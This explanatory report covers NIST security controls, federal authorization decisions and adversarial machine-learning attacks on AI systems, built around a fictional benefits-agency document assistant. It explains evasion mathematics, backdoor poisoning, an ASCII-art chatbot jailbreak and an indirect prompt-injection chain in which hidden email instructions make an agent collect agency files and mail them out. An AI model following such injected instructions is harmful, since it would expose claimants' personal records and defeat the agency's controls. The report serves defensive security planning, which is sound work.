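# Security controls for AI in US federal systems: NIST overlays and the authorization decision

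## What does it take for a federal system to be authorized?

A US federal information system may not go into service until a senior official, called the authorizing official, has accepted its security risk in writing. This decision is called an authorization to operate (ATO). Most of the evidence for this decision concerns controls, which are safeguards that range from rules on who may log in to checks on an agency's suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the Commerce Department, lists these controls in a catalogue, Special Publication (SP) 800-53.

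NIST wrote the catalogue for computer systems in general, and agencies also use it for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some attacks on AI systems have no close counterpart in ordinary software. An attacker can tamper with a model's training data or craft an input that the model misreads. By querying a model repeatedly, an attacker can copy it or extract its training data. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document, which a language model may then follow. How well the controls protect against these attacks depends in part on who chooses the controls, who checks them and what the official may do when some are missing.

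### The law and the seven steps

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires agencies to protect federal systems. Its core provision, the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information in proportion to the harm that would follow if someone disclosed, altered or destroyed it without authority. The duty also covers systems that a contractor runs for the agency, so it still applies when an agency rents a model from a vendor. The agency must test the controls of every system in its inventory at least once a year and have a process for documenting how it corrects deficiencies.

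That provision does not use the term ATO, and it leaves the method to standards and policy. Circular A-130, a policy from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies to follow the seven-step process in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018). The Defense Department has adopted this framework, and its *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) breaks the steps into 47 tasks, each with a responsible role.

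| Step | What happens | Main roles at the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The organization fills key roles, sets its tolerance for risk and draws the system's boundary | Agency head, system owner, authorizing official |
| Categorize | The owner rates the harm that a security failure could do | System owner; the authorizing official approves |
| Select | The owner chooses controls, adjusts them and writes a security plan | System owner; the authorizing official approves |
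| Implement | The owner puts the controls in place and records any departure from the plan | System owner |
| Assess | An assessor checks the controls and reports the findings | Control assessor, whom the authorizing official selects |
| Authorize | The official weighs the remaining risk and decides | Authorizing official |
| Monitor | The owner tracks changes, the assessor retests, and the official revisits the decision | All three |

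The authorizing official is therefore involved before the final decision. By the time the evidence arrives, the official (or a designated representative) has already approved the system's rating, the list of controls and the plan for testing them. A threat that nobody raised at those earlier points is unlikely to come up at the end, since the assessor tests what the plan contains.

### From a rating of harm to a baseline

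Categorization follows Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*. The system owner considers the loss of three things: confidentiality (the wrong people see information), integrity (someone alters or destroys it without authority) and availability (people cannot reach it when they need it). Each gets a rating. Low means that the loss could have a limited adverse effect on the agency's work, its assets or individuals; moderate means a serious effect, and high a severe or catastrophic one. A companion standard, FIPS 200, then sets the level of the whole system at the highest of the ratings:

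system impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

This is the "high water mark" rule. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B) justifies it on the grounds that a breach of one objective usually damages the others. It also supplies a baseline, or starting set of controls, for each of the three levels. National security systems, which handle intelligence, military or classified work, use baselines from CNSS Instruction 1253 instead.

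Many controls in the catalogue belong to no baseline, and an agency gets them only if it decides to add them. NIST also states the assumptions behind its baselines. It assumed a general-purpose system on a network with many users, but did not assume malicious insiders or advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded attackers who work at one target for a long time. An agency that faces such attackers will probably need additional controls, because a system with its full baseline in place can still lack protections that NIST would expect against a foreign intelligence service.

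### The anatomy of a control

NIST's control catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), sorts controls into 20 families, such as access control (AC) and system and information integrity (SI). NIST revises it in small steps; the August 27, 2025 release added one control and two enhancements.

AC-6, least privilege, is a typical entry. Its base text, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Least Privilege*, requires an organization to grant only the access needed for assigned tasks. The rule covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", so it also applies to a language model acting for a user. AC-6 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one.

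Numbered enhancements follow the base text and strengthen the control. AC-6(1) covers access to security functions, such as creating accounts or changing what the system logs. Its wording, which also appears in the web copy *AC-6 Least Privilege*, begins "Authorize access for" and then leaves a blank, called an organization-defined parameter, for the organization to fill with individuals or roles. Once the agency has filled it, the value becomes a permanent part of the control for that system. Two agencies can therefore both implement AC-6(1) and give this access to very different numbers of people.

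Each entry also has a discussion, which explains the control's purpose and gives examples. In the discussion of AC-6, NIST advises organizations to consider creating extra accounts or processes so that each can have narrower rights. The discussion is guidance and imposes no requirement, so an agency that ignores an AI attack NIST mentions only there has not, strictly speaking, failed the control.

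### Tailoring and overlays

Agencies are supposed to tailor a baseline to each system by filling in parameters, adding controls against particular threats, and dropping controls for technology the system does not use. If a control is infeasible or too costly, the agency can substitute a compensating control that gives comparable protection. It can also rely on common controls, such as guards at a shared data center, that another part of the organization provides for many systems.

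An agency may consider cost and schedule in these choices, but NIST does not allow it to remove controls arbitrarily. The agency must account for every control in the baseline and record its reason for leaving any out, and it may not remove controls that law or policy requires.

An overlay is a published set of tailoring decisions for a whole class of systems. Experts on industrial control equipment, for example, decide once which controls to add or remove, how to interpret the others and what parameter values to use, and every owner of such equipment can start from those decisions. NIST's *Overlay Overview* says that experts can derive an overlay from a baseline or build it independently. Overlays are unsuitable for a single system, because tailoring already covers that case. Each owner may still need to tailor the overlay to their own system. The case for an overlay is strongest where a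 technology departs from the assumptions behind the baselines or faces a threat that those assumptions omit.

### What the assessor examines

Once the controls are in place, an assessor checks them against the security plan, using procedures that NIST (2022) publishes as SP 800-53A. The procedures use three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing whether mechanisms work as intended. The web notes *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* list four kinds of things to assess, which are specifications, mechanisms, activities and people. For AC-6, an assessor might read the access policy, ask administrators how they grant rights, then log in as an ordinary user and try to open something forbidden.

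The assessor checks whether each control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and has the desired effect. Assessors have traditionally given each control a pass or a fail, but NIST points out that several controls usually work together, so the overall protection may remain intact when one fails. It suggests that agencies group controls by the capability they jointly provide, such as secure remote login, and judge how serious a failure is by its effect on that capability.

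Remaining weaknesses go into a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which lists them with planned fixes and dates. An agency that cannot afford to fix them all ranks them, taking into account the system's impact level and how much risk each one poses to the organization. The plan also reflects the agency's reasons for accepting certain weaknesses, so a listed weakness will not necessarily be fixed soon.

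### What the official may decide

The system owner now sends the authorizing official a package containing an executive summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports and the POA&M. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the authorizing official is the chief information officer, while for nuclear command and control systems it is the commander of US Strategic Command. The Defense Department requires its authorizing officials to be government personnel with expertise in the system's technology, which is a hard requirement to meet when the technology is new.

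If the official finds the risk acceptable, the system receives an authorization to operate (ATO). Under NIST's framework, every ATO has terms and, unless the system has moved to ongoing authorization, an end date. The official can limit the number of users, require additional logging, disable some functions or approve a short trial before all the controls are ready. NIST treats such restrictions as part of an ordinary ATO, while the Defense Department lists "ATO with conditions" as a separate decision. In either case, an authorized system can have known weaknesses that the official has accepted.

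The official denies authorization when the risk is unacceptable and no immediate step can reduce it enough. A new system then stays out of service, and one already running must stop. The official can also rescind an earlier authorization, for instance because the owner has let the monitoring lapse.

When an agency buys a shared or cloud service instead of building its own system, it can issue an authorization to use, which relies on the package behind another federal body's ATO. The agency avoids a second full assessment, but the official who signs accepts the risk to the agency's own information and may first ask the provider for more controls or evidence. A system that has passed a complete initial review and has a sound monitoring program can move to ongoing authorization, which has no fixed end date. The official then reviews the risk at set intervals or after events that the agency has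 named in advance.

### What an AI system adds

Most current AI systems depend on machine learning, which means developers train a model on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. During training, software adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples, which are called the training data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. Inference is running the finished model on new input.

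A predictive model returns a label or a score, such as the likelihood that a payment is fraudulent. A large language model generates text in response to input text, called the prompt. Besides the user's question, the prompt often includes the developer's standing instructions and any documents that the surrounding software has fetched. That software may also let the model call tools, such as a search engine or a mail program. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions toward a goal.

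Weights and training data therefore need protection in their own right, alongside servers and accounts. NIST is writing overlays for AI, and its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists both among the components the project will address. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order of September 29 told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI". The new term refers to the same technology, and NIST has not changed its older documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies still say AI.

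### The document assistant

A fictional system, the document assistant, serves as an example. A benefits agency has licensed a language model from a vendor and fine-tuned it on past correspondence. When an employee asks a question, the software searches the agency's files, copies the relevant passages into the prompt and returns the model's answer. The assistant also reads email from the public and can send replies. Because it uses tools to act, it is an agent, though it has few tools.

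The files contain personal details whose disclosure could seriously harm people, so the owner rates confidentiality as moderate. Integrity is also moderate, because a wrong reply could cost someone a payment. Availability is low, since staff could answer the mail themselves for a few days. The highest rating is moderate, so the moderate baseline applies. If a risk assessment supports it, the agency may still tailor that baseline to the low availability rating by leaving out CP-2(1), a contingency planning enhancement that serves only availability.

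AC-6, the least privilege control, is in the moderate baseline and covers processes acting on behalf of users, such as the assistant. The agency must decide which files the assistant needs for its work and whether it needs to send messages that no employee has read. One agency might give the assistant access to every file its staff can open, while another might limit it to files on the current case. Both could claim to have applied least privilege if they justified their choices in writing.

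## How do attacks on machine learning work?

To judge whether AC-6 and the other controls protect the document assistant, an agency needs to know what attackers can do to it. NIST's main reference on the subject is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defenses by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). Adversarial machine learning studies attacks that exploit how models learn from data, so the taxonomy leaves out ordinary break-ins to the servers that run a model. Researchers wrote more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024, and the taxonomy covers only the most widely studied and currently effective attacks. NIST describes the taxonomy as voluntary guidelines, so it does not by itself oblige an agency to do anything.

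### How NIST sorts the attacks

The taxonomy first separates predictive systems from generative ones. Within each group, it classifies attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants, what the attacker can access and how much the attacker knows.

During training, an attacker might control some of the data, its labels (the correct answers), the model's parameters or the training code. After deployment, attackers mostly manipulate the model's inputs. A backdoor usually needs both kinds of access, because the attacker plants a trigger during training and later includes it in an input.

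Attackers' goals closely follow the three security objectives in FIPS 199. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make its outputs wrong or obtain restricted information. The taxonomy labels the last a privacy compromise, even when the secret is the model's own weights. Generative systems add a fourth goal, misuse, in which a user gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's output.

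An attacker's access ranges from control of the training data or the model to query access, which means only sending inputs and seeing the results. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. Few outsiders have full knowledge, but testers use white-box attacks to see how a system would perform in the worst case.

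| Attack | NIST ID | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Adds or alters training examples so that the model later misbehaves |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Plants hidden behavior that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011, .026, .051 | Tampers with the model's parameters directly |
| Evasion | NISTAML.022; black-box form .025 | Changes an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output |
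| Energy-latency attack | NISTAML.014 | Sends inputs that make the model use unusual amounts of time or energy |
| Model extraction | NISTAML.031 | Copies a model's function or parameters by querying it |
| Reconstruction | NISTAML.032 | Infers the content of training records |
| Membership inference | NISTAML.033 | Works out whether a given record was in the training data |
| Prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | Writes text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions |
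| Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | Puts such text in content that the model will read |

The 2025 edition introduced the index of IDs. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a slide deck by the edition's lead author, lists several benefits, including that people can refer to a specific attack and that companies can more easily build products that check compliance. For example, an assessor could write NISTAML.022 in a test plan, and a vendor would know that it meant evasion.

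However, the IDs do not match attacks one to one. Model poisoning has three IDs, while the single ID for prompt injection appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Counting IDs could therefore give an agency a misleading measure of its coverage. In June 2025 NIST reported an error on the first page of the index by Vassilev and colleagues, and it plans to correct the error in a later update.

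### The draft successor

On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released SP 2400-102 E2026, an initial public draft of a successor to the 2025 report, with comments open until December 18. Its contents and IDs may still change, and the 2025 report remains the latest final edition. The draft has the same title as the 2025 report, and Hamin and four co-authors (2026) all worked on both.

The main change is a focus on agents. The draft has a general index of attacks and a new, separate index of attacks on agents. The 2025 edition covered agent security in less than a page. Vassilev described research on agent security in 2025 as still in its early stages.

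Agents have the weaknesses of the generative models inside them, and their tools increase the possible damage. An attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to run code or send data out of the system. In a January notice in the Federal Register (2026), NIST wrote that research by its staff had demonstrated the risks of hijacking, and that some organizations were responding with established practices such as least privilege. The document assistant reads mail from strangers and can send replies, so its owner would probably need both of the draft's indexes.

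### How small changes add up

Evasion is the clearest example of how these attacks differ from ordinary hacking. The attacker alters an input to make the model err, and researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In image recognition, the change can be too faint for a person to notice.

NIST's index lists evasion only for predictive systems. At the benefits agency, the target would likely be a filter that screens incoming mail, while the language model is more exposed to prompt injection. But attacks on language models can also resemble evasion. In one attack on chatbots, researchers drew a forbidden term as a picture made of text characters and obtained harmful information that the chatbot withheld when they typed the word normally.

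The basic method reuses the mathematics of training. Developers train a model with a loss function L, which measures how far the output is from the correct answer, and they adjust the weights to make L smaller. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input x to make L larger. The gradient ∇L, calculated with respect to the input, gives the direction in which to move each input value. In the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, the attacker takes a single step:

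x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x' is the adversarial example and ε is the most that any one value may change. The sign function keeps only the direction of each part of the gradient, so each value moves up or down by ε.

A simple linear model shows why this works. Suppose a program checks scanned documents for forgery. Each scan has 1,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. The program multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and flags the document if the total is above zero. One forgery scores 4, so the program catches it.

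The forger now darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.05 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but all of them push in the same direction:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5

The score falls from 4 to −1, and the forgery passes.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.16 (0.005 multiplied by the square root of 1,000). The forger's changes therefore shift the score about 32 times as much as noise does, and with 100,000 pixels the ratio would be about 316. A developer who tested the program only on scans with ordinary dust and blur could reasonably conclude that it was reliable.

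Modern neural networks are not linear, but over short distances they often behave enough like linear models for one step to work. Stronger attacks take many steps. In projected gradient descent, the attacker repeats a small gradient step and, whenever the result exceeds the allowed change, moves it back within the limit. The attacker can aim for a particular wrong answer or accept any wrong answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built single perturbations that each caused errors on most images and also worked on networks with different designs.

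### Attacks without access to the model

An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient exactly. Someone who can only send queries has to estimate it or do without it. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by altering the input slightly and measuring how the score changes. Testing one pixel at a time would take about 1,000 queries for a single step against the forgery checker, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer queries.

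If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label and move it closer to the original input by trial and error, keeping the wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

Some attackers can prepare without querying the target. They train a substitute model, use its weights to build adversarial examples, and then try those examples on the real system. The examples often work there too, because models that perform the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between answers. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection system in a related way, using what they learned from a model they had trained themselves. An agency can make evasion harder by keeping its model's weights secret and limiting queries, but these measures do not rule it out.

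### Evasion in the physical world

An attacker often cannot edit the pixels that reach a model and has to alter the object in front of the camera. The alteration must work at different distances and angles and in different light, so researchers optimize it over many simulated views instead of one image. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs and caused a classifier to misread them. Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid face recognition or pass as someone else.

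Criminals often use cruder methods. Several state workforce agencies used ID.me, a face recognition service, to verify identities. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in order to claim pandemic unemployment benefits fraudulently. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driver's licenses verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

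Apruzzese and colleagues found similarly simple methods in attacks on a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, they identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping and blurring rather than optimization. This suggests that an agency should test for simple disguises as well as the mathematically stronger attacks that dominate the research.

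### Defenses and what they cost

Many published defenses against evasion have failed. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 defenses. Designers had often tested their defenses against relatively weak attacks, but a capable attacker studies the defense and adapts to it. Some defenses only hid the gradient, and researchers bypassed several of these by approximating the gradient. A vendor's claim of robustness is therefore weak evidence unless the testers knew how the defense worked and tried to defeat it.

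Vassilev and colleagues identify three approaches that have held up better. In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and includes them with their correct answers. In mathematical terms, the developer looks for weights that achieve

min (average of max L(x + δ)), with no part of δ larger than ε

The maximum represents the attacker's choice of the most damaging change δ to each example. The developer then adjusts the weights to make the average loss on these worst cases as small as possible. If computing each attack takes ten steps, training requires roughly eleven times the usual computation. The model also usually becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs. Its resistance depends on the attacks used in training, so training against faint pixel changes gives little assurance that the model will resist stickers.

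Randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. The system adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer. For a choice between two answers, no change smaller than the following radius can alter the result:

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

The noise has standard deviation σ, and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

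The forgery checker shows the limits of this guarantee. With σ = 0.5, about 99.4% of noisy copies of the original forgery still score above zero, which gives a radius of about 1.26. The forger's change has a length of 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.58. The altered forgery passes, but the certificate is still correct because the change is larger than the guaranteed radius. Smoothing also reduces accuracy, requires many runs of the model for each decision and typically certifies only some inputs.

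The third approach, formal verification, uses mathematical proof tools to check a model's output for every input within a set region. Researchers first applied it to small networks and have since extended it to larger ones. It still requires a lot of computation and can handle only certain network operations.

In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still considered it an open problem to design a model that resists evasion and stays accurate. Vassilev advises organizations to accept trade-offs and set priorities for each use. For instance, more false alarms may be acceptable from a forgery checker that sends doubtful documents to a human examiner than from one that rejects applications automatically.

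### MITRE ATLAS

NIST's taxonomy defines kinds of attack, but an agency also needs to know how an intruder might combine them and which ones people have used. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, maintains a public knowledge base that covers both, called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). MITRE (2023) modeled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacker behavior in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS draws on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security teams. One case study describes an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system that led to losses of more than $77 million.

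ATLAS is organized by tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage of an intrusion, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. Several techniques in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) would fit an attack on the document assistant. An attacker could first find out which tools the assistant has ("Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions"). The attacker could then send an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant collect passages from the agency's files ("Data from AI Services: RAG Databases") and mail them out ("Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation"). RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means copying fetched passages into the prompt.

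In NIST's taxonomy, the same attack would be indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). That label is enough to put the threat in a security plan. The ATLAS sequence is more useful for deciding where to intervene, since the agency could hide the tool definitions, restrict the file search or block the outgoing message.

MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique. A feasible technique has worked in research, a demonstrated one has worked in a realistic test, and a realized one has appeared in an actual attack. An agency with a limited budget might deal with the realized techniques first, but it should not treat the others as harmless, because ATLAS depends partly on victims and researchers reporting what they find.

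The record is growing quickly, especially for agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase had contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. In February 2026, it mapped attack patterns involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS techniques and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on (MITRE, 2026).

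### Why there may be no code to patch

A security team can usually correct the code behind an ordinary software flaw and confirm that the attack no longer works. AI systems have such flaws too. Some model file formats let an attacker run code when someone loads the file, and Vassilev cites a recorded vulnerability of this type in TensorFlow, a machine learning library.

Evasion is harder to fix because the weakness lies in what the model has learned. No single weight in the forgery checker is wrong. Each contributes 0.005 to the attack, and each also helps the checker recognize real forgeries. Setting one to zero would leave 99.9% of the attack's effect in place. Inspecting the weights of a large model does not help much either. Vassilev calls them "meaningless to scan", since no one can tell from the weights alone how the model behaves.

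The developer may therefore have to retrain the model. Retraining can change outputs unrelated to the attack, so the agency would need to repeat tests that the old model had passed. Attackers may also find new inputs that fool the new version. NIST (2026) published a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Meanwhile, the agency can limit the harm from a wrong output, for instance by having an employee read each of the document assistant's replies before it goes out.

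## Do the standard control baselines cover these attacks?

The full moderate baseline only partly protects a system against these attacks. Its controls protect the accounts, files and networks around a model reasonably well, but few of them limit what the model does with an ordinary-looking input. For example, the catalogue's enhancement for human reviews, AC-4(9), could require an employee to check the document assistant's replies, but it isn't in any baseline. The benefits agency could therefore implement every moderate control and still let the assistant email strangers without human review.

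There are three kinds of gap, and they need different remedies. Some useful controls lie outside the baseline, so the agency has to add them. Others are in the baseline, but agencies tend to apply them to ordinary software and overlook the model. The catalogue has no control for some properties an agency would want in a model.

### Useful controls outside the baseline

SA-11(2) requires a system's developer to carry out threat modeling, which means working out who might attack the system and how. Anyone who did this for the document assistant would notice that it reads mail from strangers and can also send mail. The moderate baseline includes the parent control, SA-11, which requires developers to test their work, but it does not include this enhancement. A developer could therefore test whether the assistant answers questions correctly without considering hostile emails.

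SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent the unauthorized removal of information (exfiltration) and to test its defenses. The moderate baseline omits SC-7(10). It includes the parent control, SC-7, and some other enhancements, which cover traffic at the system's boundary. A reply from the assistant is permitted traffic even if it contains someone else's records.

NIST (2026) worked through 11 controls in its January outline of an overlay for predictive AI, and six of them, including these two, are outside the moderate baseline. NIST chose the 11 as illustrations, so the proportion is weak evidence about the catalogue as a whole. SR-4 (provenance) is also missing from the moderate baseline, and from every other baseline. It requires an organization to document where components and data came from, which would help with a training set of uncertain origin.

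These gaps are the easiest to close because NIST encourages agencies to add controls from the catalogue to a baseline when a risk assessment shows a need. However, someone has to raise the AI attack during that assessment, and SA-11(2), the control most likely to prompt someone to do so, is one of the missing controls.

### Controls that agencies read too narrowly

RA-5, vulnerability monitoring and scanning, is in all three baselines. Scanning tools typically compare installed software with lists of known flaws and look for unsafe settings. They could find an outdated machine learning library, but they would not find a backdoor in the assistant's weights, because no public list covers a model that the agency fine-tuned itself. The agency could scan every month, fix every finding and truthfully report that it had implemented RA-5 while the backdoor remained.

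In its outline, NIST recommends scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. It also advises organizations to consider how to adapt their tools to model files and machine learning libraries. The second suggestion matters more, because scanning after each retraining achieves little if the scanner cannot assess the model.

CM-2 requires a baseline configuration, which is an agreed record of the system's components and settings. A typical record would include the operating system and library versions, but it might leave out the model's weights, the fine-tuning data and the software that prepares the data. If it left out the weights, someone could replace them and the system would still match its record. NIST therefore suggests that organizations include data, pipelines and model settings in the baseline.

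CM-4, which requires staff to analyze the effects of a change before making it, has a similar weakness. Staff might treat a new sentence in the assistant's standing instructions as a routine edit. NIST warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a predictive model's behavior, and the same is probably true of a language model.

NIST adds discussion to all 11 entries and a suggested parameter value to RA-5, but it leaves the requirements unchanged. Since discussion is only guidance, an agency could keep its narrow reading and still pass an assessment. The broader reading has practical effect only if the agency writes it into the security plan, so that the assessor tests against it.

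### A property that no control states

An agency would like to know that a model's behavior stays within limits even when someone is trying to mislead it. In mathematical terms, the requirement would be

f(x) ∈ S for every x in X

Here X is the set of inputs that an attacker could submit, f(x) is the system's response and S is the set of responses that the agency can accept. For the forgery checker, this could mean that any forgery it detects is still detected after changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. For the document assistant, it could mean that no email can make it send one person's records to another.

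The closest control in the moderate baseline is SI-10, information input validation, which covers properties such as format, length and range. The altered forgery would pass these checks as long as it still had 1,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. An email with hidden instructions would also pass, because it is a valid email. SI-10(3), an enhancement outside the baseline, requires the system to behave predictably, but only when it receives invalid inputs.

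The agency can enforce some limits outside the model. If the mail software lets the assistant reply only to the person who wrote in, that limit holds no matter what text the model generates. AC-4, information flow enforcement, covers such a rule and is in the moderate baseline. But the reply could still contain another person's details. The forgery checker has no equivalent safeguard, because the model is the only component that can recognize a forgery.

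NIST could add a control requiring full resistance to these attacks, but developers cannot yet reliably achieve it. Most system owners would have to list the same weakness in their POA&Ms with no realistic date for a fix. A requirement to measure resistance would be more practical. NIST's outline includes a step toward this in SA-15(1), quality metrics, which is outside the moderate baseline. NIST suggests that the metrics include resilience to known types of attack and that organizations not deploy a model that falls short. The results would show an official how the model performed against the attacks testers tried, but not how it would respond to every possible input.

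### What the published mappings found

MITRE's *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella et al., 2025) is the most detailed public mapping of AI threats to SP 800-53. It starts with 40 threats, most of them linked to ATLAS techniques, and divides a system into four elements: the environment (such as servers and networks), the AI platform, the models and the data. For each threat, it lists the controls relevant to each element and describes the risk that would remain. It also provides interview questions for assessors.

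The result is a list of 100 controls and enhancements that they recommend for the security plans of AI systems. By the baseline labels in the list, 78 are in the moderate baseline, 7 are only in the high baseline and 15 are in none. (The 78 include four program management controls, which NIST applies to whole organizations and assigns to no security baseline.)

The number of relevant controls in the moderate baseline is a poor measure of how much risk they remove, so it doesn't follow that the baseline provides about three-quarters of the necessary protection. Kressel and colleagues list six controls for indirect prompt injection, all of them in the moderate baseline, but they write that these controls can be only so effective because hostile text can come from any data source the agency does not control. For evasion they list three controls, of which only SI-10 is in the moderate baseline.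 For model poisoning they list only SR-3 (supply chain controls and processes).

The MITRE and NIST selections also differ. Of the 11 controls in NIST's outline, only AC-6, CM-2 and RA-5 appear in the MITRE list in the same form. For four more, the list has the parent control but not the enhancement. The other four, including SA-11(2), are missing altogether. The selections differ partly because NIST was giving examples for predictive AI, while MITRE also covered language models. But there is no authoritative mapping to check either selection against, and experts can reasonably disagree. For mappings drafted by language models, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends measuring how well raters agree on a sample of controls, for example 20 to 30, using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement.

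The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, is broader. Released in September 2026, it links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO and the EU AI Act. The vulnerabilities come from four source lists and concern language models, agents and data security. This breadth helps a vendor that has to satisfy several regulators, but a federal agency may need to search for the relevant part. In an earlier version described on pkgstats, a site about software packages, the SP 800-53 controls appear in the mapping for SP 800-82, NIST's guide for industrial control equipment.

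### The document assistant, attack by attack

The table applies controls from the moderate baseline to the document assistant and the filter that screens its incoming mail. Its pairings of attacks and controls follow MITRE's mapping and NIST's outline.

| Attack | Baseline controls that help | What they can stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | AC-6 (least privilege), SI-10 (input validation) | Staff without the necessary rights editing the fine-tuning files; malformed records | Misleading letters from the public that later become training examples |
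| Backdoor or other tampering with the model | SI-7 (integrity checks), SR-3 (supply chain controls) | Someone replacing the weights after delivery; purchases from unvetted suppliers | A backdoor already in the model when a trusted vendor delivers it |
| Evasion of the mail filter | SI-10 | Messages in an invalid format | A valid message that the filter misjudges |
| Model extraction | AC-3 (access enforcement), SI-4(2) (automated monitoring) | Direct copying of the weights; conspicuous bursts of queries | Slow copying through ordinary questions |
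| Membership inference and reconstruction | AC-6, SC-28 (protection of stored information) | Unauthorized reading of the training files | Personal details that a user infers from the model's answers |
| Direct prompt injection | AC-3 | Use of the assistant by people without an account | Manipulation by an employee with legitimate access |
| Indirect prompt injection | AC-6 | Access to files and tools that the assistant does not need | Misuse of the files and tools that it does need |
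| Energy-latency attack | SC-5 (denial-of-service protection) | Large floods of requests | A few requests that each take unusual computing effort |

In every row, the remaining attack uses a channel that the agency opened on purpose. The public is supposed to write letters, the vendor to deliver a model, and employees to ask questions. Closing the channel would stop the attack but also end the service.

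The damage a hostile email can do therefore depends heavily on how narrowly the agency applies AC-6. The email puts one person's file at risk if the assistant can search only the current case, but could expose thousands if the assistant has its users' full access.

### What release 5.2.0 changed

SP 800-53 release 5.2.0, a minor revision from August 2025, did little for AI systems. NIST (2025) issued it in response to an executive order on cybersecurity, to make software updates and patches more secure and reliable. NIST's announcement does not mention AI.

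NIST added three new entries, SA-24 (design for cyber resiliency), SA-15(13) (a standard format for logs) and SI-2(7) (root cause analysis), according to its *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a page it still updates. It also revised SI-7(12), on checking software integrity, and the discussions of six other entries, but did not change the baselines.

Parts of NIST's *Draft SP 800-53 Controls on Secure and Reliable Patches Available for Comment* (2025) could help indirectly. It lists "least privilege for functions and tools" among its topics, which is good advice for securing an agent. Root cause analysis would be useful for flaws in the software around a model, but less useful for evasion, where the cause may be spread across thousands of weights.

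The revision also shows how quickly NIST can act. It published the draft on July 22, took comments for two weeks and finished on August 27, 36 days later. In November 2026, NIST's catalogue page showed a notice about that release and none about a later one.

### Interpretation or new controls?

One view is that the catalogue already covers AI and that agencies only need to interpret it properly. NIST wrote the controls for any system that processes, stores or transmits information, and intended them to remain useful as technologies and threats change. It kept the wording abstract and expects organizations to supply the details. For instance, SC-4 requires a system to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared resources, which engineers usually take to mean memory and disks. An assistant's weights act as a shared resource in much the same way if they reproduce one claimant's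 letter in a reply to another.

MITRE's framework supports this view because all 100 of its recommendations come from the existing catalogue. Agencies can also keep their current assessors and procedures, and they do not have to wait for NIST to write anything new.

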